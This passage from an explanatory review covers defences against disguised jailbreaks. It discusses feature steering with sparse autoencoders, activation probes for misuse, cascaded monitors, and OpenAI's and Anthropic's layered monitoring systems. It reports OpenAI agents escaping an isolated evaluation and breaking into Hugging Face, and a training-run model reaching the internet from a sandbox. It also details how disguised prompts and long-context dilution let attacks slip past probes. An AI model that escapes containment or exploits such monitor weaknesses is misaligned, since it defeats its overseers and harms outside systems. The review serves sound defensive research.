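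The labels of the chosen features are inconclusive. In Llama, the highest-ranked feature had a relevant label, about legal limits on speech, but others had labels about musicians and health-conscious drinks. All of the top 25 features were weaker when the request was inside the frame than when it appeared alone, and 19 never fired inside the frame. The frames apparently work in part by suppressing features that the plain request activates, and steering restores them. Nobody has shown what each of these features does in the model.

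The selection procedure seems to matter. When the team compared whole prompts in Llama, or kept the matched tokens but dropped the statistical tests, the balance of safety and usefulness got worse. When they removed both steps, the model became very safe but nearly useless. When they built the ordinary vector from only the matched tokens, steering harder with it did not improve safety. Across the 13 SAEs they tested for the Gemma models, neither better reconstruction nor fewer active features consistently improved the results.

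### Disguised requests with harmless twins

*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look like ordinary work. Its dataset, GUISE, has 900 harmful requests in 45 scenarios, covering hate, crime, violence, pornography and self-harm. Each request has a plausible setting, such as a novel, a game or a professional task, and is paired with a harmless request on a similar subject. More than a third of the settings are fictional. The prompts mostly use the polite vocabulary of ordinary tasks, so a filter that looks for alarming words would find little to flag.

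Ding and colleagues had a language model write 900 requests, then tried them on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model with no training as an assistant. Qwen initially gave harmful answers to 78.7 per cent of the requests. After the language model revised those that had failed to draw harmful answers, the rate rose to 90.3 per cent. The team used 600 of the requests to set up the defences and the other 300 to test them.

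GUISE is a hard test for the unsteered model because the team kept rewriting prompts until they worked on it. The prompts are less effective on other models. Without steering, Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model, gave harmful answers to only 15.2 per cent of them, although Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT did so for 57.0 per cent. Nobody revised the prompts against a steered model, so GUISE doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by adapting to the steering.

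### Suppressing one set of features and enhancing another

Ding and colleagues argue that strengthening refusal may not be enough when a disguised request has already led the model toward a harmful answer. Their method, REINS, therefore weakens features that support the harmful answer and strengthens features that support refusal.

REINS chooses which features to suppress separately for each prompt. It first has the unsteered model write the opening of an answer, which the user never sees. It then takes the most relevant words from this draft and estimates how much each feature contributed to them, multiplying the feature's strength by how quickly the probability of those words would change with that strength. A feature with a strength of 4 and a rate of 0.5 scores 2, while one with a strength of 10 and a rate of 0.01 scores only 0.1. After giving less weight to features associated with refusal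 or formatting, REINS sets the dozen highest-scoring features to zero throughout the real answer.

The refusal features stay the same for every prompt. The team measured each feature's average strength on written refusals ($\mu_{\text{ref}}$), on ordinary answers ($\mu_{\text{neu}}$) and on the model's own harmful answers ($\mu_{\text{orig}}$), then computed

$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{ref}} - \max(\mu_{\text{neu}},\, \mu_{\text{orig}})$$

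A feature that averages 5 on refusals, 4 on ordinary answers and 1 on harmful ones scores 1, because it is nearly as active on ordinary answers as on refusals. If it averaged 0 on ordinary answers, it would score 4. REINS adds the highest-scoring features over the first few tokens, when the model begins either to refuse or to answer.

Suppression alone reduced harmful answers, but the model often drifted into harmless text instead of refusing the request. Enhancement alone produced more refusals, but the model still gave many harmful answers.

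For one test request about money laundering, the features that REINS suppressed included ones for finding drugs and looking up private addresses. Of the 25 features it suppressed most often in the 4-billion-parameter model, 23 responded to harmful, manipulative or private material. These features may therefore support unsafe help on several subjects, including ones they don't describe.

REINS takes more computing than CC-Delta, which uses a single precomputed vector. It drafts an answer, traces the answer's causes and then edits SAE features in many layers, and it took about 7.8 seconds per harmful prompt on one data-centre processor.

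### When broken output counts as safe

Ding and colleagues sorted every answer into one of four groups: harmful, a clear refusal, harmless without a refusal, or collapsed. Collapsed answers were empty, repetitive, contradictory or otherwise unusable. These are the results on the 300 test prompts:

| Method (all figures in %) | Harmful | Refused | Other harmless | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
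| No steering | 90.3 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Random features set to zero | 90.4 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Refusal-SAE | 65.0 | 2.3 | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| SAE-SSV | 78.4 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 2.3 |
| CorrSteer | 43.7 | 23.7 | 12.3 | 20.3 |
| REINS | 26.3 | 63.7 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| REINS with gate | 26.7 | 62.7 | 8.3 | 2.3 |

With Refusal-SAE, the model gave about a quarter fewer harmful answers, but collapse accounted for nearly three-quarters of that drop, and the model refused slightly less often than before. With CorrSteer, Cho and colleagues' method, collapse contributed as much to the improvement as refusals did. On AdvBench, a collection of direct harmful requests, CorrSteer's harmful rate was 0 per cent because every answer had collapsed. With REINS, refusals accounted for 60 points of the 64-point fall in the harmful rate on GUISE.

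The older methods had some disadvantages in this comparison. Ding and colleagues present Refusal-SAE as the method of O'Brien and colleagues, who amplified a feature for refusal. But their version suppresses features that are more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, so its poor result is little evidence about O'Brien's method. CorrSteer learns from a model's own refusals, and this model almost never refused. On two other benchmarks, where the unsteered model probably refused more often, CorrSteer reduced harmful answers to 20.0 and 15.0 per cent with little or no collapse. REINS still did better on both, with less than 7 per cent.

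CC-Delta's results show the same problem, because a safety score that measures only harmful content can be nearly perfect for a broken model. With no limit on lost usefulness, its safety scores reached about 99 in all four models, but fluency fell from nearly 100 to 20 in one model and to 6 or less in the others. The team measured fluency on answers to harmful requests, where nonsense might be tolerable if the model still worked normally otherwise, but instruction following also fell by 40 to 57 points.

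An SAE can also lower the success rate of jailbreaks without steering. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted SAEs into models from four families and changed no features. The success rate of jailbreaks fell by up to a factor of five, perhaps because the imperfect reconstruction disrupted what the attacks relied on. A study of steering should therefore show that changing its chosen features has an effect beyond that of inserting the SAE. CC-Delta meets this requirement because it adds the reconstruction error back, so a shift of zero would leave the model unchanged. In the REINS study, setting random features to zero left the harmful rate at 90.4 per cent, so the choice of features probably mattered.

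### What the gate spares

Without a gate, REINS makes the model perform much worse. It changed 26.4 per cent of the model's answers on a set of exam questions and lowered the model's score for open-ended conversation from 7.25 to 3.15 out of 10. The model also followed about half as many instructions correctly as before.

The gate averages each SAE feature over the prompt and compares the result with the typical difference between harmful and harmless prompts. REINS runs only if the match is close enough. The gate turned REINS on for 99.3 per cent of the harmful test prompts, so almost all of the protection remained. It also cut the share of changed exam answers to 0.1 per cent and brought the conversation score back to 7.22.

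The harmless twins are a harder test than the exam questions because their subjects are closer to those of the harmful requests. The unsteered model refused 3.7 per cent of them. The refusal rate rose to 22.3 per cent with REINS and was 4.7 per cent with the gate.

These results may overstate how well the gate recognises harm. The team set the threshold using harmless examples that included the twins. In most of the published examples, the harmful request is long and has an elaborate setting, while its twin is a short factual question, so a gate could separate many of these pairs by length or style. A novelist's request for help with a dark but harmless scene might look much more like the harmful requests, and a test with such prompts would show whether the gate can tell them apart.

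### How far the REINS results reach

The main results come from a small model that had never been trained to behave as an assistant. In the 2-billion-parameter version, REINS reduced harmful answers nearly as much, from 88.7 to 24.8 per cent, but the model refused less often and collapsed on 12.8 per cent of prompts. In Gemma-3-1B-IT, the only model in the study with assistant training, harmful answers fell only from 82.0 to 51.7 per cent, and 8.0 per cent of answers collapsed. That model is also the smallest, so the weaker result may be due more to size than to training. These tests don't show how much REINS would add to a large commercial model that already refuses most such requests.

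The figures also depend on the judge. Across nine unsteered models, GPT-4o-mini classified 72.9 per cent of the answers to GUISE as harmful, compared with 54.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 46.3 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The judges agreed much more closely on the steered model, classifying between 20.0 and 26.3 per cent of its answers as harmful. Another judge would therefore probably have produced a starting figure below 90.3 per cent and a smaller improvement.

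Even on the reported figures, the steered model answered about 79 of the 300 harmful requests, and an attacker can try more than once. If each new disguise had an independent 26 per cent chance of working, at least one of three tries would succeed 60 per cent of the time. Real attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower, but it could also be higher if the attacker learns from each reply. Ding and colleagues did not test REINS against an attacker who revises prompts or one who knows which features it uses.

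### Training on simulated attacks

Chen and colleagues tried to avoid relying on known jailbreaks altogether. They train a small network to give any activation a score, *f*, which is higher where the model tends to refuse. Steering then moves the activation in several small steps, each in the direction that raises the score fastest:

$$\mathbf{h}_{k+1} = \mathbf{h}_k + \eta\,\nabla f(\mathbf{h}_k)$$

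Here η sets the size of each step. Training makes *f* nearly flat around the activations of harmless prompts, so they hardly move, and steep around those of harmful prompts that have got past refusal. To represent these harmful prompts, the team uses artificial activations instead of real jailbreaks, and keeps generating new ones that the current version handles badly.

On six kinds of attack, the average harm grade fell to between 4.0 and 5.3 in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. AlphaSteer, which was trained on real jailbreaks, scored between 4.5 and 5.9, so the simulated attacks were at least as useful for training as the real ones. The models also refused more borderline but harmless questions, with refusals rising from 7.4 to 16.6 per cent in Llama, from 1.7 to 20.7 per cent in Mistral and from 4.6 to 23.3 per cent in Qwen.

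Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the steering. They attacked the Mistral model with optimized strings, the kind that mild steering mostly stopped in Phi-3 Mini. The average harm grade was 7.1 when the strings were optimized without taking the steering into account, 12.6 when they were optimized against the steered model, and 15.5 when the optimizer also had access to the scoring network and searched for activations that would be hard for the steering to correct. The grade without steering was 63.3, so most of the protection remained. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one model and one kind of attack, and it didn't include requests disguised in fluent language.

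The wording of the training examples can matter a lot. *CounterSteer* (2026) uses steering to protect AI agents from instructions hidden in the material they read. Its defence stopped every adaptive attacker tested from making the agent use the wrong tool. But attackers who only wanted to alter the details of an action succeeded in 13 of 18 cases, although just 30 per cent of their individual attempts worked. Their most effective wordings were mild corrections, while the researchers had fitted the steering direction to authoritative instructions.

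## Monitoring live traffic from inside the model

A steering safeguard will miss some disguised requests, so developers also watch conversations for signs of misuse and act on what they find. A second language model can read every conversation, but if it is as capable as the model it watches, it could double the cost of the service, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). By comparison, a probe adds almost no computation, because it only reads activations the model already computes.

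Live traffic is hard to monitor because it varies so much. A probe trained on short, tidy examples must also work on million-token code bases, conversations that change direction halfway, and alarming questions that security engineers ask for legitimate reasons.

### From activations to an action

As the model reads a text, it computes an activation for every token. The probe uses the activations from one layer, often near the middle, to score each token. A rule then combines the token scores into one number for the whole text. If that number passes a threshold, the service acts, for example by blocking the answer or sending the conversation to a slower, more careful check.

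In the simplest version, the rule is an average. Write $\mathbf{x}_j$ for the activation of token *j*, **w** for the probe's learned list of weights and *n* for the number of tokens. Then

$$s_j = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j,\qquad S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S+b)}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of one token, *S* is the average score and *b* is a learned offset. The last formula converts the result into a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the text is more likely to be harmful.

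Suppose **w** is (0.5, 1, −0.5). A token with the activation (2, 1, 0) scores 2, and one with (0, 0, 2) scores −1. A text made of these two tokens averages 0.5, so with *b* at zero, *p* is 0.62. A service would flag the text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

Averaging token scores works well when the whole text is about one thing, but badly when a short harmful passage sits in a long harmless text. Suppose that harmless tokens score −1, tokens in a harmful passage score 4, and the service flags any text with an average above zero. A 50-token harmful passage in a 100-token prompt gives an average of 1.5, so the service flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt that is otherwise ordinary code, the same passage gives an average of −0.9997, almost the same as code alone. The passage would have to fill a fifth of the prompt, or 180,000 tokens, before the average reached zero.

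Taking the highest token score instead would catch the passage wherever it was. But a long text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59 per cent chance.

Many practical rules fall somewhere between the average and the maximum. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), proposed a moving average, which gives half its weight to the newest token and half to everything before it:

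$$E_j=\tfrac{1}{2}s_j+\tfrac{1}{2}E_{j-1}$$

The probe then uses the highest value that *E* reaches. If *E* is at −1, one token with a score of 4 raises it to 1.5, and a second such token immediately after raises it to 2.75. A sustained harmful passage therefore counts for more than a single odd word.

### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions, and ordinary programming requests can look similar too. The probes classify the model's input, not its answer.

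The team trained most of its probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and kept very long prompts and jailbreaks for testing. To make long harmless prompts, it surrounded ordinary programming questions with whole code repositories. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. It made long attacks similarly, placing the harmful request before, after or among the repositories.

The linear probe that averages its scores missed 14 per cent of the short attacks and 99 per cent of the long ones, much as expected from the arithmetic.

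An attention probe still missed 88 per cent of the long attacks, although it should do better because it learns which tokens to give more weight. Even if each of the 50 harmful tokens in the earlier example had 100 times the weight of a harmless one, together they would have less than 1 per cent of the total weight.

Kramár and colleagues therefore changed how the probe combines its scores. An attention probe can have several heads, each of which learns its own way of scoring tokens. One new design, MultiMax, adds up the highest token score from each head. Another slides a ten-token window along the text, takes the attention-weighted average of the scores in each window and keeps the highest result. The team also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. After about 2,500 designs,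 it had found probes that closed roughly half the gap in test error between the attention probe and the best possible result. These probes relied on maximum scores, much as MultiMax does.

The table shows how often a selection of the monitors flagged harmless prompts and how often they missed attacks.

| Monitor (all figures in %) | Short harmless flagged | Long harmless flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
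|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 6.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 3.5 |
| Attention probe, switched to maximum scores | 1.9 | 44.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 21.9 |
| Attention probe, ten-token windows | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 0.1 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
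| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 2.0 |

Switching to maximum scores caught every long attack but flagged 44 per cent of the long harmless prompts. The probe with ten-token windows avoided most missed attacks and most false alarms, so the team chose it for further experiments. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because activations for texts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training chips' memory.

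The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. It gives the least weight to a false alarm on a harmless security question. This weighting suits a service with millions of ordinary users, but a monitor can miss many attacks of one kind and still have a low error.

In Kramár and colleagues' main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have a lower weighted error than any probe, so the results don't support their claim that one probe outperforms all the language models they tested. The differences are small and the error bars wide, which suggests that the best probes are about as accurate as the language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probes are better on some data. For example, the chosen probe flagged 6.7 per cent of harmless security questions, compared with 14.1 per cent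 for Flash.

Conversations that become harmful over several turns remained hard to detect, although the training data included some. The chosen probe missed 26 per cent of these attacks and Flash missed 14 per cent. The moving-average probe missed only 5 per cent, but it flagged 75 per cent of harmless conversations about security, so it was probably reacting to the subject more than to the intent.

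In the team's adaptive red teaming test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as part of a story. An automatic grader then checked that the rewritten prompt still drew a harmful answer, so that passing a harmless rewrite wouldn't count as a miss. The chosen probe missed 42 per cent of these prompts, about five times its miss rate on plain attacks. Flash missed 21 per cent and Pro 34 per cent.

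Despite its name, the test involved little adapting, because the rewriter had one attempt and no feedback. The team first tried an attacker that revised its prompts over many rounds, but dropped it because it did not do significantly better. The extra rounds may have added little because the monitors were already easy to get past. Kramár and colleagues accept that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

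Google has nevertheless deployed misuse probes informed by this research in public versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from the test sets, not the deployed system.

### Calling in a language model when the probe is unsure

A probe is cheap but brittle, while a language model copes better with unfamiliar text and costs far more. A cascade combines them by giving the probe two thresholds:

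$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{allow} & \text{if } p\le\tau_1\\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1<p<\tau_2\\ \text{flag} & \text{if } p\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, the service would allow a prompt that scores 0.05 and flag one that scores 0.95, both without further checks. A prompt that scores 0.5 would go to the language model.

When Kramár and colleagues sent 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. This is possible because the two make different mistakes. The probe is usually right when its score is extreme, and Flash can overrule a correct decision, so sending Flash more prompts eventually increased the error. Flash also worked better as the second stage than the larger, more expensive Pro at every cost level.

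Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade that beat Flash cost about a fiftieth as much. If every prompt cost the same to check, sending 8 per cent of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. Both figures can be right if the uncertain prompts were much shorter than average, or if the larger saving comes from a setting that sent fewer prompts to Flash. Most of the settings had overlapping confidence intervals, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

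Cunningham and colleagues had already found that probes work as a first stage. Their linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the main model's size, while needing almost no extra computing. A detector made by retraining only the main model's final layer outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

Anthropic's later system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also starts with a probe. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* points out that this probe reads every layer and evaluates the request together with the answer, while the Gemini probes read one layer and only the input. Reading the answer gives a monitor another chance to catch an attack, because a request disguised as a story may look harmless, but the answer still has to contain the information the attacker wants.

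A cascade, like a gate, fails when its first check confidently scores a harmful prompt as harmless. A better language model can't fix this because it never sees the prompt. Lowering the first check's threshold reduces the risk but sends more prompts to the language model, which uses more compute.

### SAE features against raw activations

The Gemini probes read raw activations. A developer could instead pass each activation through an SAE and train the probe on the feature strengths. This makes the probe easier to inspect, because the developer can see whether it depends on a feature for phone numbers or on something irrelevant. But an SAE loses part of every activation, which may include information the probe needs.

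Most comparisons have gone against SAEs. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) summarizes the earlier research. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that probes on SAE features did not usually outperform probes on raw activations. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAE probes also generalized less well to unfamiliar data, and announced that they were giving SAE research a lower priority. Four of them later worked on the Gemini probes, and their main comparison in that work does not include SAE probes.

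Tillman and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, reached a more favourable conclusion in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They found that SAE probes did better than probes on raw activations when a service can spare little computing while the model runs. When it can spare more, they recommend prompting the model about the monitoring task and then probing the resulting activations.

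The best case for SAE probes comes from Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that wanted to remove personal data from messages to its AI agents before processing them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a detector for this data that had to work in English and Japanese and miss as little as possible. For privacy reasons, the team couldn't train it on real customers' data, so they used messages written by a language model and had to hope that the detector would also work on real ones.

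The detector uses activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that runs alongside the one answering the customer and processes the same messages. An SAE converts each activation from the middle of Llama into values for 32,768 features, and a classifier then labels each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

Raw-activation probes and SAE probes were both usable on the artificial messages, but the SAE probes performed much better on real ones. The gap was largest with the simpler raw-activation probes. Attention probes came closer to the SAE probes but still did worse, even after the team tried many settings.

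When the team asked the same Llama model to find the personal data, its F1 score was 51 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the SAE probe. F1 combines the share of personal data found with the share of flags that were correct. The model's activations therefore contained information that its written answers did not include. Goodfire estimates that the probe cost a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, both of which were about as accurate as the probe.

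But DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the team fine-tuned for the task, matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data and was better at finding at least half of each piece. Goodfire argues for probes mainly because they are convenient. Once the service is running Llama, adding a probe for something new adds very little overhead and doesn't affect the existing probes, while a fine-tuned detector would have to be retrained or supplemented with a second one to do the same.

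Goodfire offers several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones. The change from artificial to real messages may have been larger than the changes in other studies. Its detector classified single tokens, while Kantamneni et al. and Smith et al. classified whole prompts. Much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. In a separate test on artificial data, the SAE probes lost their advantage when all the text was in English.

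The size of the SAE may matter too. Goodfire's had 8 features per activation dimension, whereas most earlier studies used 32. Feature splitting tends to be worse in a larger SAE, which may have separate features for different kinds of address. If the artificial messages contain only some of those kinds, a probe trained on them may learn to use the features for those and ignore the others.

A probe on raw activations may also more easily learn the wrong cue, such as the style of machine-written text. If the SAE has no strong feature for that style, a probe on the SAE's features must use other cues. Nobody has tested this on Rakuten's detector.

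On this evidence, a developer with plenty of realistic labelled data has little reason to add an SAE to a monitor, except to see what the monitor depends on. A developer with only artificial data should try monitors with and without an SAE. Rakuten's customers had no reason to hide their phone numbers from the detector, so the detector's success is weak evidence of whether SAE probes would do better against someone trying to avoid detection.

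### OpenAI's layers

The monitors described so far look for misuse by customers. In a post of 29 October 2026, OpenAI described a system that looks mainly for misbehaviour by its own AI agents, such as deception or breaking into systems without permission. OpenAI had expanded the system after July, when agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on the post, OpenAI admitted that its misbehaviour monitors had not been running during that evaluation.

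The system has four layers, each more expensive than the one before:

| Layer | What does the checking | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | Flag concerning patterns inside the model |
| 1 | A language model | Reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
| 2 | An investigating agent | Reads the full history and can run code to examine evidence |
| 3 | Automated investigation, for sensitive work | Compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person |

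OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much misbehaviour as possible, even if they raise many false alarms. It also sends the next layer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes did not flag. According to Diario TI, OpenAI includes this sample because it is still working out whether the probes detect new kinds of misbehaviour.

The sample is more useful for estimating how many bad sessions the probes miss than for stopping incidents. Any particular bad session has only a 1-in-20 chance of being sampled, and the language model still has to recognise it. Suppose the probes leave a million sessions unflagged, 40 of them bad. The sample would contain 50,000 sessions, including 2 of the bad ones on average. From those 2, OpenAI could estimate that the probes had missed about 40, but the estimate would be rough, and there is a 13 per cent chance that the sample would contain no bad sessions.

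According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI bypasses the probes for its largest reinforcement learning runs, which train models by rewarding successful behaviour, and sends them straight to the language model. It does the same with traffic from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, which could mean that they flagged too much of this activity or that OpenAI did not trust them to flag enough. The language model checks each turn of this work as it ends, and checks again whenever the agent summarizes earlier work to free up space.

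OpenAI tested the system by replaying the July incident. The monitors alerted the company's security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the test, and nobody has published an independent check.

A real incident in September is better evidence. A model in a training run got access to the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating 3 minutes later. But if this was one of the runs that bypass the probes, the language model detected it without them. OpenAI's results are therefore stronger evidence for layered monitoring as a whole than for reading activations.

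OpenAI also uses activation monitors against misuse. Its research index, *Safety Systems*, lists a post about monitors that help detect and interrupt policy violations in real time. By 18 November 2026, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was monitoring its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including every internal use that involved tools.

### What a flag is worth

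Suppose again that a service has a million sessions a day, 100 of them harmful, but that its monitor now catches 93 per cent of harmful sessions and has a false-positive rate of 5.5 per cent. Each day it flags 93 harmful sessions and 54,995 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 590 is correct.

Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more than catching the last few harmful sessions. If the monitor caught all 100 but its false-positive rate stayed the same, nearly every flag would still be wrong. With the Gemini probe's error rates on short prompts, the service would catch 91 harmful sessions and wrongly flag about 7,000. That is a large improvement, but only one flag in 78 would be correct.

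A second check makes the flags useful by leaving few enough sessions for a team of people to read. Suppose a language model reviews the 55,088 flagged sessions, identifies 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly keeps 1 per cent of the harmless ones. That leaves 84 harmful sessions and 550 harmless ones. The language model has to read only 5.5 per cent of the traffic.

This assumes that the language model judges the wrongly flagged sessions as accurately as any others, which is optimistic. A second monitor is more likely to flag a harmless session if the probe has already flagged it. If the language model also flagged 10 per cent of the probe's false positives, the team would have to read about 5,500 harmless sessions along with the 84 harmful ones. Each extra stage also misses some of the harmful sessions. Here the probe misses 7 and the language model misses another 9.

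If the service instead suspended every user with a flagged session, it would punish tens of thousands of innocent people a day to stop fewer than a hundred guilty ones. It would also keep punishing the same kinds of people. The Gemini probe wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts but 6.7 per cent of harmless security questions. If each security question had an independent 6.7 per cent chance of being flagged, an engineer who asked ten a day would have a 50 per cent chance of at least one false alarm on any given day. Repeated flags on one account are therefore weaker evidence of bad intent than they seem, since they may simply result from the user's job.

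OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* treats a flag as a reason to review what an agent did, not as proof that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed its instructions. For some requests, the monitoring can also stop the agent automatically. A service can reasonably stop an agent on a less certain signal than it would need to close an account, because a wrongly stopped agent can usually resume after a review. For the most dangerous subjects, a service can hold back an answer while a second monitor checks the conversation, which makes an innocent user wait briefly. OpenAI also advises developers to keep human approval for actions with serious consequences, because its monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

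## How internal monitors and interventions fare against people trying to defeat them

The Gemini probes did badly against a language model that rewrote each attack only once. Anthropic tested its own probes for much longer, paying people to attack them for more than 1,700 hours in total. These probes are part of the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026. The system is designed to stop requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

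### Judging the prompt and the answer together

Anthropic's earlier system used two text classifiers, language models trained to flag dangerous content, one for the prompt and one for the answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but increased computation by 23.7 per cent and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless queries.

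Further testing found attacks that succeeded because neither the prompt nor the answer looked dangerous on its own. These attacks make the model less capable, which limits what an attacker gains. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74 per cent normally, 49 per cent under one such attack and 32 per cent under another. But the difference suggests that some attacks weaken the model much less than others, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that attackers could probably find ones that weaken it even less.

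Anthropic replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the prompt. It checks the prompt first and then rechecks the exchange every few tokens while the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through. This worked well enough that the team dropped the separate answer classifier, but the new system still needed 50 per cent more computing than the old one. To reduce this, the team put a smaller exchange classifier in front, which passed about 10 per cent of traffic to the larger one. In the final system, a probe replaced the smaller classifier.

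To compare the four systems, Anthropic gave testers eight questions about these weapons and offered up to $35,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all eight. An attack counted as high-risk if it drew answers to at least six questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Real queries refused (%) |
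|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The final system uses by far the least compute of the four. Anthropic's headline figure of a 40-fold saving is relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most. Compared with the oldest system, the saving is about 29-fold. The probe accounts for a factor of eight, and the rest comes mainly from the cascade and newer, more efficient classifiers.

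The refusal rate improved less than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic ran the final system on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything, and found that it would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries. In its summary, Anthropic describes these as harmless queries, but the paper's figure covers all queries, so some of the refusals may have been correct. Anthropic also compares this rate with the 0.38 per cent reported for the original system, but in the paper's own comparison the older design refused only 0.073 per cent. Both intermediate systems in that comparison refused fewer queries than the final one.

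### Training a probe to follow an answer

Anthropic's probe joins the activations from every layer into one list. In training, the team averages the probe's token scores over the latest 16 tokens.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, which creates a problem for a probe that has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless sentences. If the label "harmful" counted equally at every token, training would push the probe to treat those sentences as suspicious too. The team therefore gives each position *t* a weight that depends on its smoothed score $\bar z_t$:

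$$a_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k/\tau}},\qquad \text{loss}=\sum_t a_t\,\ell(y,\bar z_t)$$

Here *y* is the label, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If an exchange has only two positions, with scores of −2 and 3, and τ is 1, the weights are 0.7 per cent and 99.3 per cent. If the exchange is harmful, the probe can treat the first position as harmless with almost no penalty. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all the penalty falls on the position with the high score. Training therefore lowers that score, which matters because a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

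The team set the probe to refuse 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations, then tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. About 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded, nearly as low as the rate for the text classifier that Anthropic later used as the second check. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, so it seems to have relied partly on the subject of the request.

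*Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

### Why two monitors can be better than one

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent of them to a text classifier. The service then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight:

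$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

How much the second monitor helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose that each monitor misses 10 per cent of attacks and the service blocks anything that either one flags. If their errors are independent, both miss 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent of attacks. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second monitor adds nothing and the service still misses 10 per cent. In general, for miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and a correlation of ρ between the misses,

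$$P(\text{both miss})=m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

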